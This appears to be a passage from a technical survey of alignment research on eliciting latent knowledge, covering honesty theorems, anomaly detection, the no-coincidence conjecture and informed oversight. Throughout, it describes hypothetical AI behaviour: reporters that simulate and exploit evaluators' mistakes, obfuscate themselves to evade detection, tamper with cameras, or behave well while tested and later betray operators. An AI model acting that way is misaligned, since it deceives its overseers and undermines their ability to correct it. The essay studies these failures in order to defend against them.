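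This counterexample works only if human reasoning is fairly easy to simulate, and some of it isn't. Suppose the operator displays an encrypted message on a screen in the vault. The operator can label questions about the message correctly, but a human simulator that starts from the footage cannot decrypt it. As Christiano and colleagues note, the direct translator could fail too, because the predictor cannot decrypt the message either. A useful training question would have an answer that is hard to work out from the footage but that the predictor has already computed. The researchers could not rule out that a set of such questions exists, and they found this case much more hopeful than the earlier ones.

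"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing reporters that wait for the last things the predictor computes. The predictor usually computes that a thief takes the diamond before it computes what the camera will show, so the direct translator can answer without waiting for the camera prediction. But a thief might first rig the camera to show the diamond forever, then steal it only if the theft is undetectable. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, even though it is not yet settled whether the thief will take it. A reporter penalized for waiting would then say that the diamond is safe.

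Comparing answers across many situations makes the human simulator easier to detect. Suppose a harmless-looking action leads to tampering 49% of the time and to a successful defense of the diamond 1% of the time, so that the footage shows a diamond in about half the cases. People don't understand the action and think each outcome has a 1% chance, so whenever the footage shows the diamond, they consider tampering and a successful defense equally likely. Over many cases, the human simulator reports tampering about 25% of the time, a safe diamond about 25% of the time, and almost never both. Two unrelated events with those frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. Trainers could penalize this gap, because the direct translator's answers don't have it.

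However, a dishonest reporter could learn to fill the gap with invented coincidences. The effort would depend mainly on the size of the human model, so with a large enough predictor, inventing coincidences would still take less effort than translation.

These counterexamples describe situations that could arise, without evidence that they do. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want a method that works however capable models become. A penalty on time or complexity might still favor the direct translator in the networks people actually train. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists.

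### Two counterexamples from the 2022 prizes

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to propose methods that could survive the known counterexamples. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, because the human simulator gives identical answers in any two worlds with identical footage, while the direct translator's answers change with the facts. But a reporter can vary its answers without reporting any facts. It can use the predictor's state as a *random seed*, the starting value from which a program generates random-looking numbers, and use those numbers to choose among the worlds a person would consider possible.

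If a person who saw the footage would be 90% sure that the diamond was safe, this reporter outputs "stolen" for about a tenth of the predictor's states, and those states have no particular connection with thefts. On training questions, where people are almost certain of the answer, the reporter is still nearly always right.

Other entrants proposed detecting the human simulator by what it contains. A reporter that simulates people must contain a model of people, so it should be easy to adapt into a program that predicts human behavior. Trainers could penalize reporters that are easy to adapt this way.

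The counterexample is a deliberately obfuscated human simulator. *Obfuscation* rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but its code is very hard to use for anything else. A strong version, indistinguishability obfuscation, rewrites any two programs of equal size with the same outputs so that they are computationally indistinguishable. The Alignment Research Center notes that many people consider this possible, and that a trainer could then do little with the reporter except run it and observe its answers. Simpler scrambling would be enough to defeat the proposals that entrants submitted.

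Obfuscation makes a program longer and slower, but if direct translation takes far more computation than simulating a person, an obfuscated simulator can still be a less computationally demanding reporter than a direct translator. Penalizing recognizable simulators rewards obfuscation, which ordinary training does not do.

### Truthfulness and honesty in causal diagrams

Friedl and colleagues replace these case-by-case arguments with theorems about *causal influence diagrams*. Such a diagram represents an agent's situation as variables joined by arrows that show which variables influence which others. Some variables are chance events, some are the agent's decisions, and one is the score that training tries to raise. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent can observe that variable when it decides.

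In one of their examples, an agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct. Besides the code itself, the diagram contains four variables:

- *Y*, whether the code is correct
- *D*, the agent's verdict
- *E*, the verdict of the evaluator, such as a human engineer
- *U*, the agent's score, which is 1 if *D* matches *E* and 0 otherwise

If the engineer can tell directly whether the code works, an arrow runs from *Y* to *E*. If the code's failures are too subtle to detect, there is no such arrow and the engineer has to guess. In both cases, the truth affects the score only through the engineer's verdict.

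The agent also has its own version of the diagram, which represents its beliefs and may be wrong. Friedl and colleagues assume that both versions contain the same variables and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. The verdict *D* = *y* is truthful if *Y* = *y*. It is honest if, for every other possible value *ŷ*,

Pr_A(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ Pr_A(*Y* = *ŷ* | observations),

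where Pr_A is the probability according to the agent's own diagram.

A soccer referee can be honest without being truthful. Suppose the referee relies on assistants who judge offside correctly 99% of the time. When they are wrong and the referee follows them, the call is honest but untruthful, and no one in the referee's position could have done better. A second referee has perfect assistants but wrongly believes they took bribes, and so overrules a correct call. That decision is also honest and untruthful, but this referee had the correct information and rejected it because of a false belief.

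Theorem 4.1 gives two conditions under which neither kind of error can occur. The agent's observations must determine the true value of *Y*, which rules out the first referee's problem. The agent must also be capable enough, which rules out the second's. An agent is capable enough if it loses little of the best possible score after any change in circumstances, such as a weather station's wind gauge jamming and reporting "no wind" every day. If both conditions hold, the agent's best guess is always true, so the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones.

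The proof builds on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, showing that an agent which adapts well to every change must have learned the environment's true causal structure. The theorem holds in almost all environments where the agent's decision affects only its score. If the agent loses at most δ of the best score, its probabilities differ from the correct ones by at most some constant times δ. The correct probability of the true value is 1. If the difference is below 1/2, the agent therefore gives the true value a probability above 1/2, so that value is its best guess.

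This is encouraging for trainers who can check every answer, because an agent scored on whether its answers are true does best by giving its best guess, even if that guess is sometimes wrong. The difficulties arise because an evaluator assigns the score.

### Evaluators who make mistakes

Suppose the engineer approves every program that contains a certain kind of memory bug. On these programs, the false verdict "correct" scores 1 and the true verdict "incorrect" scores 0. An agent that can recognize the bug will also learn that the engineer misses it. In general, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that achieves the best possible score is dishonest, because it gives the evaluator's answer where its own best guess differs (Theorem 5.1). Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an *evaluation simulator*, a broader version of the human simulator.

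Random mistakes are less harmful. If the engineer presses the wrong button on a random 10% of programs, the true verdict matches the recorded one 90% of the time, so it is still the best answer.

The theorem is about agents with the best possible score, so even one learnable kind of labeling mistake rules out honesty. Christiano and colleagues expect actual training to tolerate more mistakes. If some penalty already favored the direct translator, a few bad labels might not outweigh it. They argue that if 10,000 examples were enough to train the direct translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable.

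In Theorem 5.2, the engineer now labels every training program correctly but would misjudge some adversarial programs, which are written to hide their failures and never appear in training. The rules "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" therefore give the same verdict on every training program, so an agent that follows either one gets a perfect score. The two rules differ only on the adversarial programs.

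The theorem applies to any training strategy that is *indifferent* between capable agents, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it could produce any agent with the best training score. Such a strategy may produce the evaluation simulator. The proof constructs a simulator that reasons perfectly and has a correct picture of the world but aims to match the evaluator, so its false verdicts come from its goal rather than a lack of ability.

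The theorem rules out a guarantee based only on the agent's answers and correct feedback on them. It does not give a probability that training will find the simulator. Indifference is an assumption about what developers know, and a better understanding of gradient descent could overturn it.

Proper scoring rules do not guarantee that a trained model will answer honestly. They make honesty the best policy for an agent trying to raise its score on the current question. But as Friedl and colleagues point out, a deployed model usually receives no score, and its answers depend on the goal it acquired during training.

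### Selecting an honest model and reaching a truthful one

Squares modulo *N* create the opposite difficulty. The labels are always correct, and the examples cover the same range of questions the model will be asked later, so the feedback clearly favors the truthful model. But if the quadratic residuosity assumption holds, no efficient training method can find that model.

Friedl and colleagues' framework does not account for this obstacle because it assumes that agents make the best possible use of what they observe. The numbers *N* and *x* determine whether *x* is a square, so under Theorem 4.1 a capable enough agent that observes them would get every question right. An efficient model has the same information but cannot use it to find the answer.

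Such a model can still be honest, but the definition of honesty is then easy to satisfy. If the model assigns 50% probability to each of "square" and "non-square", neither is less probable than the other, so both answers count as honest. The agents in these theorems must name a value and cannot state a probability or reply "I don't know".

The two limits call for different remedies.

| Change to training | Honest model and evaluation simulator have the same score | No efficient training reaches the truthful model |
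|---|---|---|
| More labels of the same kind | no help | no help |
| A strictly proper scoring rule | no help | rewards reporting 50% over guessing |
| Correct labels where evaluators now err | helps in the cases covered | no help, since labels are already correct |
| Rewards or penalties based on the model's internals | may help | no help |
| A faster algorithm or the trapdoor | helps only if it improves the evaluator | makes the truthful model reachable |

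Theorem 5.2 would not apply to an evaluator that never erred under any circumstances, but few questions have such an evaluator. The other exception is a training strategy that is not indifferent, meaning that it favors some capable agents over others for reasons besides their answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using feedback from interpretability methods, which try to read a network's internal calculations.

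Penalties on time and complexity would also end the indifference. The causal diagrams cannot show whether these penalties would work, because they assume a perfect reasoner that can simulate its evaluator without using any computation. A real model needs computation to do this. Christiano and colleagues were most hopeful about the case where simulating a person takes more computation than reporting what the predictor has already worked out. Limited computing power prevents a model from finding some true answers, but it could also help trainers by preventing the model from simulating a human.

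*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to overcome evaluators' mistakes by changing the training data. It conditions a language model on a range of oversight quality during training, then asks in deployment for the answers that an "ideal" evaluator would want. The Alignment Research Center objected to a similar idea in 2022, on the grounds that a model trained on labels tagged by how carefully they were made may just learn how the labels with each tag are produced. No real process has produced labels with the "ideal" tag, so we can't tell what the model will do when given that tag. In the terms of Theorem 5.2, the training data still contains no case in which every available evaluator is wrong and the ideal one is right.

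None of these methods would help a model recognize squares modulo *N*, because an honest reporter can convey only what the predictor has computed. If the thief left an encrypted note in the vault, the direct translator could tell the owner that the diamond was gone, but not what the note contained.

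## When a model's prediction can arise in two ways that cannot be told apart

The vault example assumed that a predictor that can foresee the camera footage also computes whether the diamond is safe. An honest reporter could then look up the result. But a predictor might correctly foresee reassuring footage without computing whether the diamond is there or someone has tampered with the cameras. Paul Christiano examines this possibility in the ARC essay that compares honest answers with primality tests, using a flawed test for prime numbers as his main example.

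### How 561 passes for a prime

The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime without searching for its factors. The tester picks a smaller number *a*, called the base, raises it to the power *n*, and divides the result by *n*. If *n* is prime, the remainder is always *a*. For example, with *n* = 15 and base 2, dividing 2¹⁵ = 32,768 by 15 leaves a remainder of 8 instead of 2, so 15 is not prime.

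The number 561 is not prime either, since it equals 3 × 11 × 17, but it passes with every base because of a coincidence among its factors. For any prime *p*, a number that *p* does not divide leaves 1 modulo *p* when raised to the power *p* − 1. For 3, 11 and 17 those powers are 2, 10 and 16, and all three divide 560. So *a*⁵⁶⁰ leaves 1 modulo each of the three primes, which means that *a*⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as *a*. (If one of the primes divides *a*, then *a*⁵⁶¹ and *a* both leave 0 modulo that prime.)

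Mathematicians call composite numbers that pass with every base Carmichael numbers. Only 43 of them are below a million, compared with 78,498 primes, so a number that passes with every base is nearly always prime.

The Miller–Rabin test uses the same powers but also looks at square roots of 1. Modulo an odd prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1, while a Carmichael number has others. The tester raises the base to the power *n* − 1. As long as the remainder is 1 and the exponent is even, the tester halves the exponent and looks again. Each new remainder is a square root of the one before. If the first remainder other than 1 is not −1, the number is composite. For 561 and base 2, the test goes as follows:

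| Power of 2 | Remainder modulo 561 |
|---|---|
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |

The square of 67 is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. Because 67 is neither 1 nor 560 (the same as −1 modulo 561), 561 cannot be prime. Only 10 of the 560 possible bases fail to show that 561 is composite, so a few random tries are enough.

### A search that finds the exceptions

Suppose people know only the Fermat test. They notice that some numbers pass with every base, and they form the concept "prime" to explain this. The concept fits almost every number they try.

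Now they use the test to search for a prime between 100 and 1,000 whose digits add up to 12. No such prime exists, because any number whose digits add up to 12 is divisible by 3. But the search still returns 561, the only number in that range that has the right digit sum and passes the test with every base. Composite numbers that pass the test are very rare among random numbers, but they can dominate the results of a search that also requires a property primes seldom have and composite numbers often do.

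Christiano's worry is that a system which searches for plans could do the same with camera footage.

| Searching for primes | Guarding the diamond |
|---|---|
| A number passes the Fermat test | The predictor foresees footage of a safe diamond |
| Usual reason: the number is prime | Usual reason: the diamond is safe |
| Rare reason: it is a Carmichael number | Rare reason: someone has tampered with the cameras |
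| A demanding search returns 561 | A search for plans in a hard situation returns tampering |
| The Miller–Rabin test separates the two | An efficient test may not exist, or training may not find it |

Tampering is dangerous when the predictor correctly predicts its effect on the footage, using the same calculations that it uses for ordinary scenes. The problem is therefore not just a lack of training data about tampering. If the predictor lacked the data to foresee the effects of some kind of tampering, the system would have no reason to choose it.

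### What would stop working

If no efficient procedure can distinguish tampering from success, the methods for eliciting latent knowledge fail at the first step. As with squares modulo *N*, no loss function could train a reporter to answer correctly, but here people urgently need the answer.

Christiano thinks interpretability would not help either. Reading a network's internal calculations is useful when a procedure for telling the two reasons apart exists but the trainers lack a loss function that rewards it. If there is no such procedure, a person could follow every step of the predictor's calculation and still be unable to tell which reason led to a good prediction, just as understanding every step of the Fermat test on 561 would not show someone that 561 is composite.

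In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Methods of this kind need an account of the world that people can follow, but Christiano expects the most accurate accounts to be opaque predictors. The debaters would then face the original problem with those predictors. He thinks this failure may at least produce an AI that is less capable than its competitors instead of one that tampers, although a large enough gap could itself be disastrous if developers did not coordinate.

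Christiano is more hopeful about using AI assistants to help people evaluate other AI systems, an approach called recursive reward modeling. It could work if people and their assistants could protect the sensors from an attacker who had the opaque predictor, even though they could not use the predictor themselves to recognize an attack. He finds this quite plausible, but it depends on facts about attack and defense that the training method does not determine. He thinks that even in pessimistic scenarios these problems might remain manageable for a long time, possibly until AI systems are well beyond human ability.

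### Do such cases exist?

ARC's preferred plan was to show that such cases don't arise because any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be distinguished efficiently. Christiano gave about a 20% chance that some precise version of this claim is true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

He also admitted in the ARC essay that he had no real counterexample. Primality testing comes close, but good primality tests exist. He wanted a function that can give the same output for two clearly different reasons, with no known efficient way to tell which reason applies to a given input.

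The lack of an example did not reassure him much. A claim about every possible circuit would have consequences for number theory, neural networks and much else, so it would be surprising if true. Counterexamples are also hard to search for when nobody can say exactly what makes two mechanisms distinct. And a computation can depend on a hidden structure without displaying it. For instance, given a list of which workers can do which jobs, a determinant calculation can show, without producing an assignment, that everyone could have a suitable job.

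Squares modulo *N* may be an example of two distinct mechanisms that produce the same result, but no definition yet exists that would settle whether they count as distinct. A number can have Jacobi symbol +1 because it is a square modulo both prime factors of *N* or because it is a square modulo neither, and under the quadratic residuosity assumption no efficient procedure can determine which. However, the two cases are equally common among random numbers. The concept "prime" explains why numbers pass the Fermat test, but nobody who watched the Jacobi symbol come out as +1 would form the concept "square" to explain it.

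Even if a distinguishing procedure always exists, training might not find it. The Miller–Rabin test is more complicated than the Fermat test, and there is no obvious recipe for turning one into the other. A general recipe would have to rediscover a reliable test without using any facts about numbers. Christiano thought the best hope was a short instruction such as "randomize these parts of the Fermat test", which seemed to him more likely to produce a randomized form of the AKS test than Miller–Rabin. That test is also reliable, and it applies much the same check as the Fermat test to polynomials: if *n* is prime, (*a* + *X*)ⁿ equals *a* + *X*ⁿ modulo *n*. He concentrated on primality because it looked like the most hopeless case, so success there would make him noticeably more optimistic about the others.

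### Can a model tamper without knowing it?

A natural answer is that a model in this position doesn't know it is tampering. It could not say whether the diamond was safe even if it tried to answer honestly, so one could call the outcome a lack of ability rather than a failure to align the model with what people want.

Christiano accepts that this may be a fair description under some definitions of knowledge. He still counts the case as a failure because, however people describe the cause, the result would be a competent AI that takes creative actions and disempowers people. He might excuse a model under a clear definition of knowledge, as one might excuse a mistake that an equally competent human could have made. But as long as the concept is vague, he fears that researchers could use it to explain away any failure they do not understand.

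Having the model accurately report its own uncertainty would give only limited protection here. The model could truthfully reply "I don't know" when people asked whether a plan involved tampering, but it would have to give the same reply about plans that really protected the diamond. Operators could reject every plan that got this reply and be left with none, or accept them all and sometimes approve a theft.

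### Hardened sensors, deliberate tampering and checks on understanding

If indistinguishable mechanisms exist, people could still try to make tampering harder than the task. They could install many redundant sensors and hire teams to attack them. Cryptography might help, for instance if the diamond contained a tag with a secret key that had to answer a new challenge in every frame of the footage. Christiano points out that even if the sensors did not detect every attack on their own, it would be enough to settle disputes about whether a recorded set of actions and observations could involve tampering, and that judges could reject anything remotely suspicious. He also notes that many frightening plans involve building or recruiting an outside agent to do the tampering, which close supervision of the AI's actions might reveal.

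He has two reservations. First, a "sensor reading" may in practice be whatever number ends up in a file in a data center, so an AI that took control of the data center could rewrite the evidence however good the cameras were. Second, the most capable systems in such a world would still favor plans that involved tampering, and only the defenders' physical advantage would stop them. One mistaken assumption or outside shock could remove that advantage.

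A less demanding aim is to build sensors that are so hard to fool by accident that random actions, or even ordinary competent ones, would almost never tamper with them. A system that kept proposing tampering would then have to be aiming at it, and the part that did the aiming might contain the distinction that the predictor lacks. Christiano considers this last step the weakest. If a predictor can foresee success without distinguishing its two causes, another part of the system may be able to propose successful plans without distinguishing them either. But the example of primes does not easily extend to proposing plans, which suggests that proposing might be different from predicting. Any system might happen upon the simple action of building another AI to do the tampering, but that second AI would itself have to aim at tampering, so the same argument could apply to it.

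The remaining suggestion is to check that the AI understands the situation. It would be very strange for a predictor to relate to human faces as the Fermat test relates to primes, because a model that understood faces so poorly would hardly know whether people were in the room. Researchers could try to define knowledge, build methods that detect any tampering the AI knows about, and then verify that it knows enough for those methods to apply. They could, for example, monitor how hard it is for the AI to answer questions about what is happening and treat a sudden increase in difficulty as a warning. Christiano calls the proposal vague, but he thinks it deserves attention because unknowing tampering is so odd.

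### Detecting unusual reasons

The project that depends most directly on distinguishing mechanisms is *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* sets out. Instead of asking a reporter whether the diamond is safe, the trainers look for a change in the reason behind the prediction:

1. Collect situations in which the cameras show the diamond and it really is there.
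2. Find an explanation of why the predictor's calculations produce such consistent images in these situations.
3. When the predictor foresees a safe diamond in a new situation, check whether the same explanation accounts for it, and raise an alarm if it doesn't.

Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a perfect fake between two frames. The images stay the same, but no longer for the usual reason, which is that light keeps bouncing off one stable arrangement of atoms. Unlike an ordinary anomaly detector, which flags unusual inputs, a mechanistic anomaly detector is meant to flag inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, even if the inputs themselves are ordinary.

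The Alignment Research Center suggests practicing on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker trains into a model. The defender receives an input that sets off a strong response and has to decide whether the backdoor caused it. Another of the center's test problems bears directly on honesty. A language model writing a story can give a character the same false statement either because the model lacks the fact or because it predicts that the character would not know the fact or would lie.

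It is hard to decide what counts as the usual reason. Suppose a thief arrives with an unfamiliar kind of drill and the AI stops the theft by an equally unfamiliar method. The diamond is safe, but not for quite the same reason as in training. A detector that flags small departures from the usual reason will raise a false alarm here, but one that tolerates them may miss tampering.

A model that behaves well only because this helps it gain power later poses a similar problem. When it betrays its operators, one could say that it does so for the same reason it behaved well before. The Center hoped that the mechanisms would still differ. In training, the model's answers would vary with its beliefs about the facts while its decision to be honest stayed fixed. In a betrayal, its strategy would start to change the answers.

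"Anomaly" has an exact meaning in a simpler setting. Suppose a trusted model reaches good answers by reasoning for a very long time, and a faster model has learned to give the same answers. An anomaly is any case in which the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would have given. The detector has to detect anomalies in about the running time of the fast model, so it can't just run the slow one. This is possible in principle because the fast model normally computes the right answer itself, and the detector only has to find that answer inside the fast model.

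It is much less clear how the slow model would help anyone build the detector. One approach is to match parts of one model's calculation with parts of the other's, but the parts may not correspond. In chess, for example, the slow model might be an exhaustive search of every line of play, which would take an astronomical amount of time, and the fast one a strong neural network. They would often choose the same move, yet there is no reason to expect anything inside the network to correspond to the branches of the search. If the slow model also searched the web or consulted people, the two models' agreement would depend on facts about the world that neither model's code contains. A perfectly clear definition of an anomaly can therefore be of little help in detecting one.

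Another proposal relies on partial tampering producing contradictory footage. If an AI tampers with only one of two cameras, their footage will conflict over whether the diamond is there. If it carries out only half of an honest plan, a thief may take the diamond, but the cameras will still show the same thing. A detector could therefore run the predictor on subsets of the AI's planned actions and reject the plan if any subset led to contradictory footage.

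A plan with 50 actions has about 10¹⁵ possible selections of actions to omit, so the detector would need a clever way to search them. An AI that hired people to do all the tampering might also escape detection, because omitting the hiring removes the whole deception at once. An AI that honestly defended its cameras against a robber would look guilty, because omitting half of its actions would let the robber reach some of the cameras, and the footage would become contradictory.

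### The no-coincidence conjecture

A departure from the usual explanation can be detected only if there is an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that any apparent outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason behind it. For instance, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why, even if they could not prove it. In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Eric Neyman (2025) turned a version of this idea into an exact statement about circuits.

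The statement concerns *reversible* circuits, in which every gate gives different outputs for different inputs, so the output always determines the input. The circuit *C* maps 3*n* bits to 3*n* bits. It has property *P* if no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros.

For a random circuit this would be an extraordinary coincidence. An input that ends in *n* zeros has 2*n* other bits, so there are 2²ⁿ such inputs. If the circuit scrambles its input thoroughly, each of their outputs has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of ending in *n* zeros. The expected number of matches is therefore

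2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ,

and the chance of no match at all is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

With *n* = 10, about a million inputs should produce 1,024 matches, and the chance of getting none is around 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. But some circuits do have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit never produces a match because it turns the final zeros into ones, and anyone who looks at its gates can see this.

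The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that all circuits with the property have some recognizable structure of this kind. More exactly, there is an efficient checking procedure *V* that receives a circuit and a text π, the proposed explanation, such that:

- for every circuit with property *P*, there is an explanation of at most polynomial length that *V* accepts;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, *V* accepts no explanation at all.

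An accepted explanation does not have to be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves the first *n* bits alone and scrambles the rest. Those first bits do not affect whether there is a match, so only 2ⁿ cases matter, the expected number of matches falls to one, and the chance of no match is about 37%. Pointing out the untouched bits makes the property plausible without proving it, and *V* should accept it as an explanation.

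This tolerance separates the conjecture from a much stronger claim. If 99% became 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that whenever a puzzle of a very general kind has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most computer scientists think this is false, and so does Neyman. The two are connected because any puzzle whose solutions are strings of *n* bits can be turned into a circuit that leaves its input unchanged if the first *n* bits solve the puzzle and flips the last *n* bits if they don't. This circuit has property *P* exactly when the puzzle has no solution. (A footnote in Neyman's post has this backwards.) A checker that never made a mistake would have to determine whether the puzzle has a solution. A checker that may be wrong about 1% of random circuits can accept this circuit just because the first 2*n* bits always pass through unchanged,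 which would never happen in a random circuit.

Neyman had to discard simpler versions of the principle. The first was about ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input, but a checker could deal with those by trying a few random inputs, and many natural kinds of random circuit give the same output every time. According to the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a version about counting triangles in random networks was true, but for reasons too simple to be informative.

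A short, checkable explanation would be something like a proof with looser standards of rigor. It would identify the structure in a circuit that accounts for a surprising behavior, in a form a program could use even if no person could understand it. The Alignment Research Center wants such explanations for why neural networks predict their training data far better than random networks do. The heuristic estimators it proposed earlier take arguments of this kind as input. The conjecture, if true, would guarantee only that the explanations exist, and finding them could still be very hard.

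### Neural networks and the state of the conjecture

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, look for a version of the conjecture closer to machine learning. They first needed random networks that behave like random functions. Each layer of a network applies a fixed activation function to each of its numbers. They show that in very wide networks the outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when this function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. Tanh meets both conditions. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a positive average, and in a deep ReLU network the outputs for different inputs grow more and more alike. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU brings its average to zero and fixes this.

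Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture concerns random tanh networks with *n* inputs and *n* outputs. The surprising property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output in which every number is negative. The checker and its explanations work as before. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

As they state it, though, the property is not surprising. Each output has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of being all negative, and there are 2ⁿ inputs, so the expected number of inputs with an all-negative output is one. If the outputs are close to independent, about 37% of random networks have no such input by chance. The checker would have to accept an explanation for each of these networks, but for at most 1% of all random networks, which is impossible. The intended conjecture needs a rarer property. For example, if only half of the output numbers had to be negative,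 the expected number of such inputs would be 2^(*n*/2), and having none would be an outrageous coincidence.

Nobody appears to have settled the original conjecture by early December 2026. ARC formulated it in 2023 and by 2025 had not worked on it directly for some time, although ARC's confidence in its research plan partly depends on the conjecture. Neyman reported in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle* that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. The only experimental evidence is slight. Neyman says small reversible circuits with the property turned out to have very obvious structure.

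Both a proof and a refutation look difficult. If the conjecture is true, Neyman suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove it, because they may be unable to rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), whose author leans towards thinking the conjecture false, points out that a refutation would prove P ≠ NP. If P equaled NP, then NP would equal coNP, so an error-free checker would exist and the conjecture would hold. A refutation could hardly rest on a single example, since a proof that some circuit has the property would itself explain why it does. It would have to show that every checker misses some circuit, without necessarily identifying the circuit.

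### From anomalies to estimates

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to a more concrete goal, outperforming random sampling, which it described in *Competing with sampling*. Suppose a program can recognize catastrophic outputs, and a developer wants to know how often a model would produce them. Running the model on random inputs is of little use if they are very rare.

Knowledge of the model's structure could help. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but about three million are enough to estimate each condition's probability separately and multiply the results.

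The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's guess that a structural explanation always makes it possible to do at least as well as sampling. Let *M* be the model's output on a random input, and let G be an estimate of its average that uses a short explanation. In the time it takes to run the model 1/ε² times, the estimate should satisfy

(G − E[*M*])² ≤ ε² Var[*M*],

where the right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples. For 10,000 samples, ε is 0.01. An explanation could pass this test by simply stating the average, so the full version requires accurate answers, on average, to a whole range of randomly chosen questions about the model.

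The estimate must also be *mechanistic*, which ARC has not managed to define precisely. Roughly, the estimator may not assume that inputs it hasn't examined behave like those it has. Suppose an explanation suggests that a model's average output is 0, and the estimator then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator puts it at 100/2ⁿ until it has a structural reason to expect 1 elsewhere. This matters for a model that might behave well whenever someone is testing it.

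In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* applied the approach to random networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. In some cases, the approach matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. Trained networks are the ones that matter for safety, and the paper describes extending the method to them as work in progress.

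Trained networks contain structure that the estimator would need as advice. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand any nontrivial problem of this type. It also says that analyzing a finished network could be hopeless in the worst case if someone had obfuscated its weights. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each structure as it forms. Anomaly detection is now an optional part of the plan and "mostly on the back burner" because nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

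Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he describes the program as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding explanations for neural networks is not much harder than training the networks, which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

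The new goal leaves the problem of tampering largely unsolved. An estimate of how often a model causes catastrophes is only as good as the program that recognizes them, and the Alignment Research Center notes that a model smarter than this program could learn to fool it. Christiano still expects that explanations, once found, will help trainers reward the causes of good footage rather than the footage itself. He has spent little time on that idea recently because he thinks finding the explanations is the harder step.

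## Checking answers with the help of a stronger, untrusted system

A trainer who cannot compute an answer can sometimes check it if the model that found the answer also supplies supporting information. Complexity theorists describe this as a *prover* (here, the model) trying to convince a *verifier* (the trainer). The verifier has limited computing time and does not trust the prover, so the method has to work even if the prover lies.

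### Why a more capable overseer may need help

An overseer who is smarter than a model may still be unable to judge the model's work unaided. Paul Christiano and Jessica Taylor pointed this out in 2016, and the difficulty became known as the *informed oversight* problem.

*Informed oversight*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, uses SHA-256 to illustrate the problem. SHA-256 is a candidate one-way function that turns any input into a 256-bit string, called its hash. Suppose a string is valuable only if it is the hash of an input consisting of the bits 111 followed by 100 more bits. A model can easily produce a valuable string by choosing such an input and hashing it. An overseer who sees only the string would have to try up to 2¹⁰⁰ inputs to tell whether it is valuable. The overseer therefore has to give valuable and worthless strings the same reward, and the model learns nothing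 about which to produce.

The overseer can fix this by rewarding the model only if it also reveals the input, which the overseer can hash and compare with the model's string. But suppose a string is instead valuable unless it is one of these hashes. The model should now pick 256 random bits, which will almost never match one. Revealing an input would prove that a string is bad, but there is no equally simple way to prove that a string is good. It is similarly hard to prove that a picture contains no hidden message. The overseer could make the model generate its string in a provably random way, but according to Arbital, this probably would not work for very different tasks.

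### Proving that a number is not a square

Questions about squares modulo 77 seem to have the same asymmetry. The root 2 proves that 4 is a square, but the obvious proof that 6 is not a square gives away the trapdoor, the factors 7 and 11. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, describe a proof that does not require sending the factors:

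1. The verifier picks a random number *r* and secretly tosses a coin.
2. On heads, the verifier sends *r*² modulo 77. On tails, it sends 6*r*² modulo 77.
3. The prover says which of the two the verifier sent.

If 6 is not a square, then *r*² is always a square and 6*r*² never is, so a prover that has the factors can always answer correctly. The table compares this case with one where the claim is false, using *r* = 2.

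| Claim | Sent on heads | Sent on tails | Can the prover tell which? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "6 is not a square" (true) | 4 | 24 | yes, because only 4 is a square |
| "4 is not a square" (false) | 4 | 16 | no, because both are squares |

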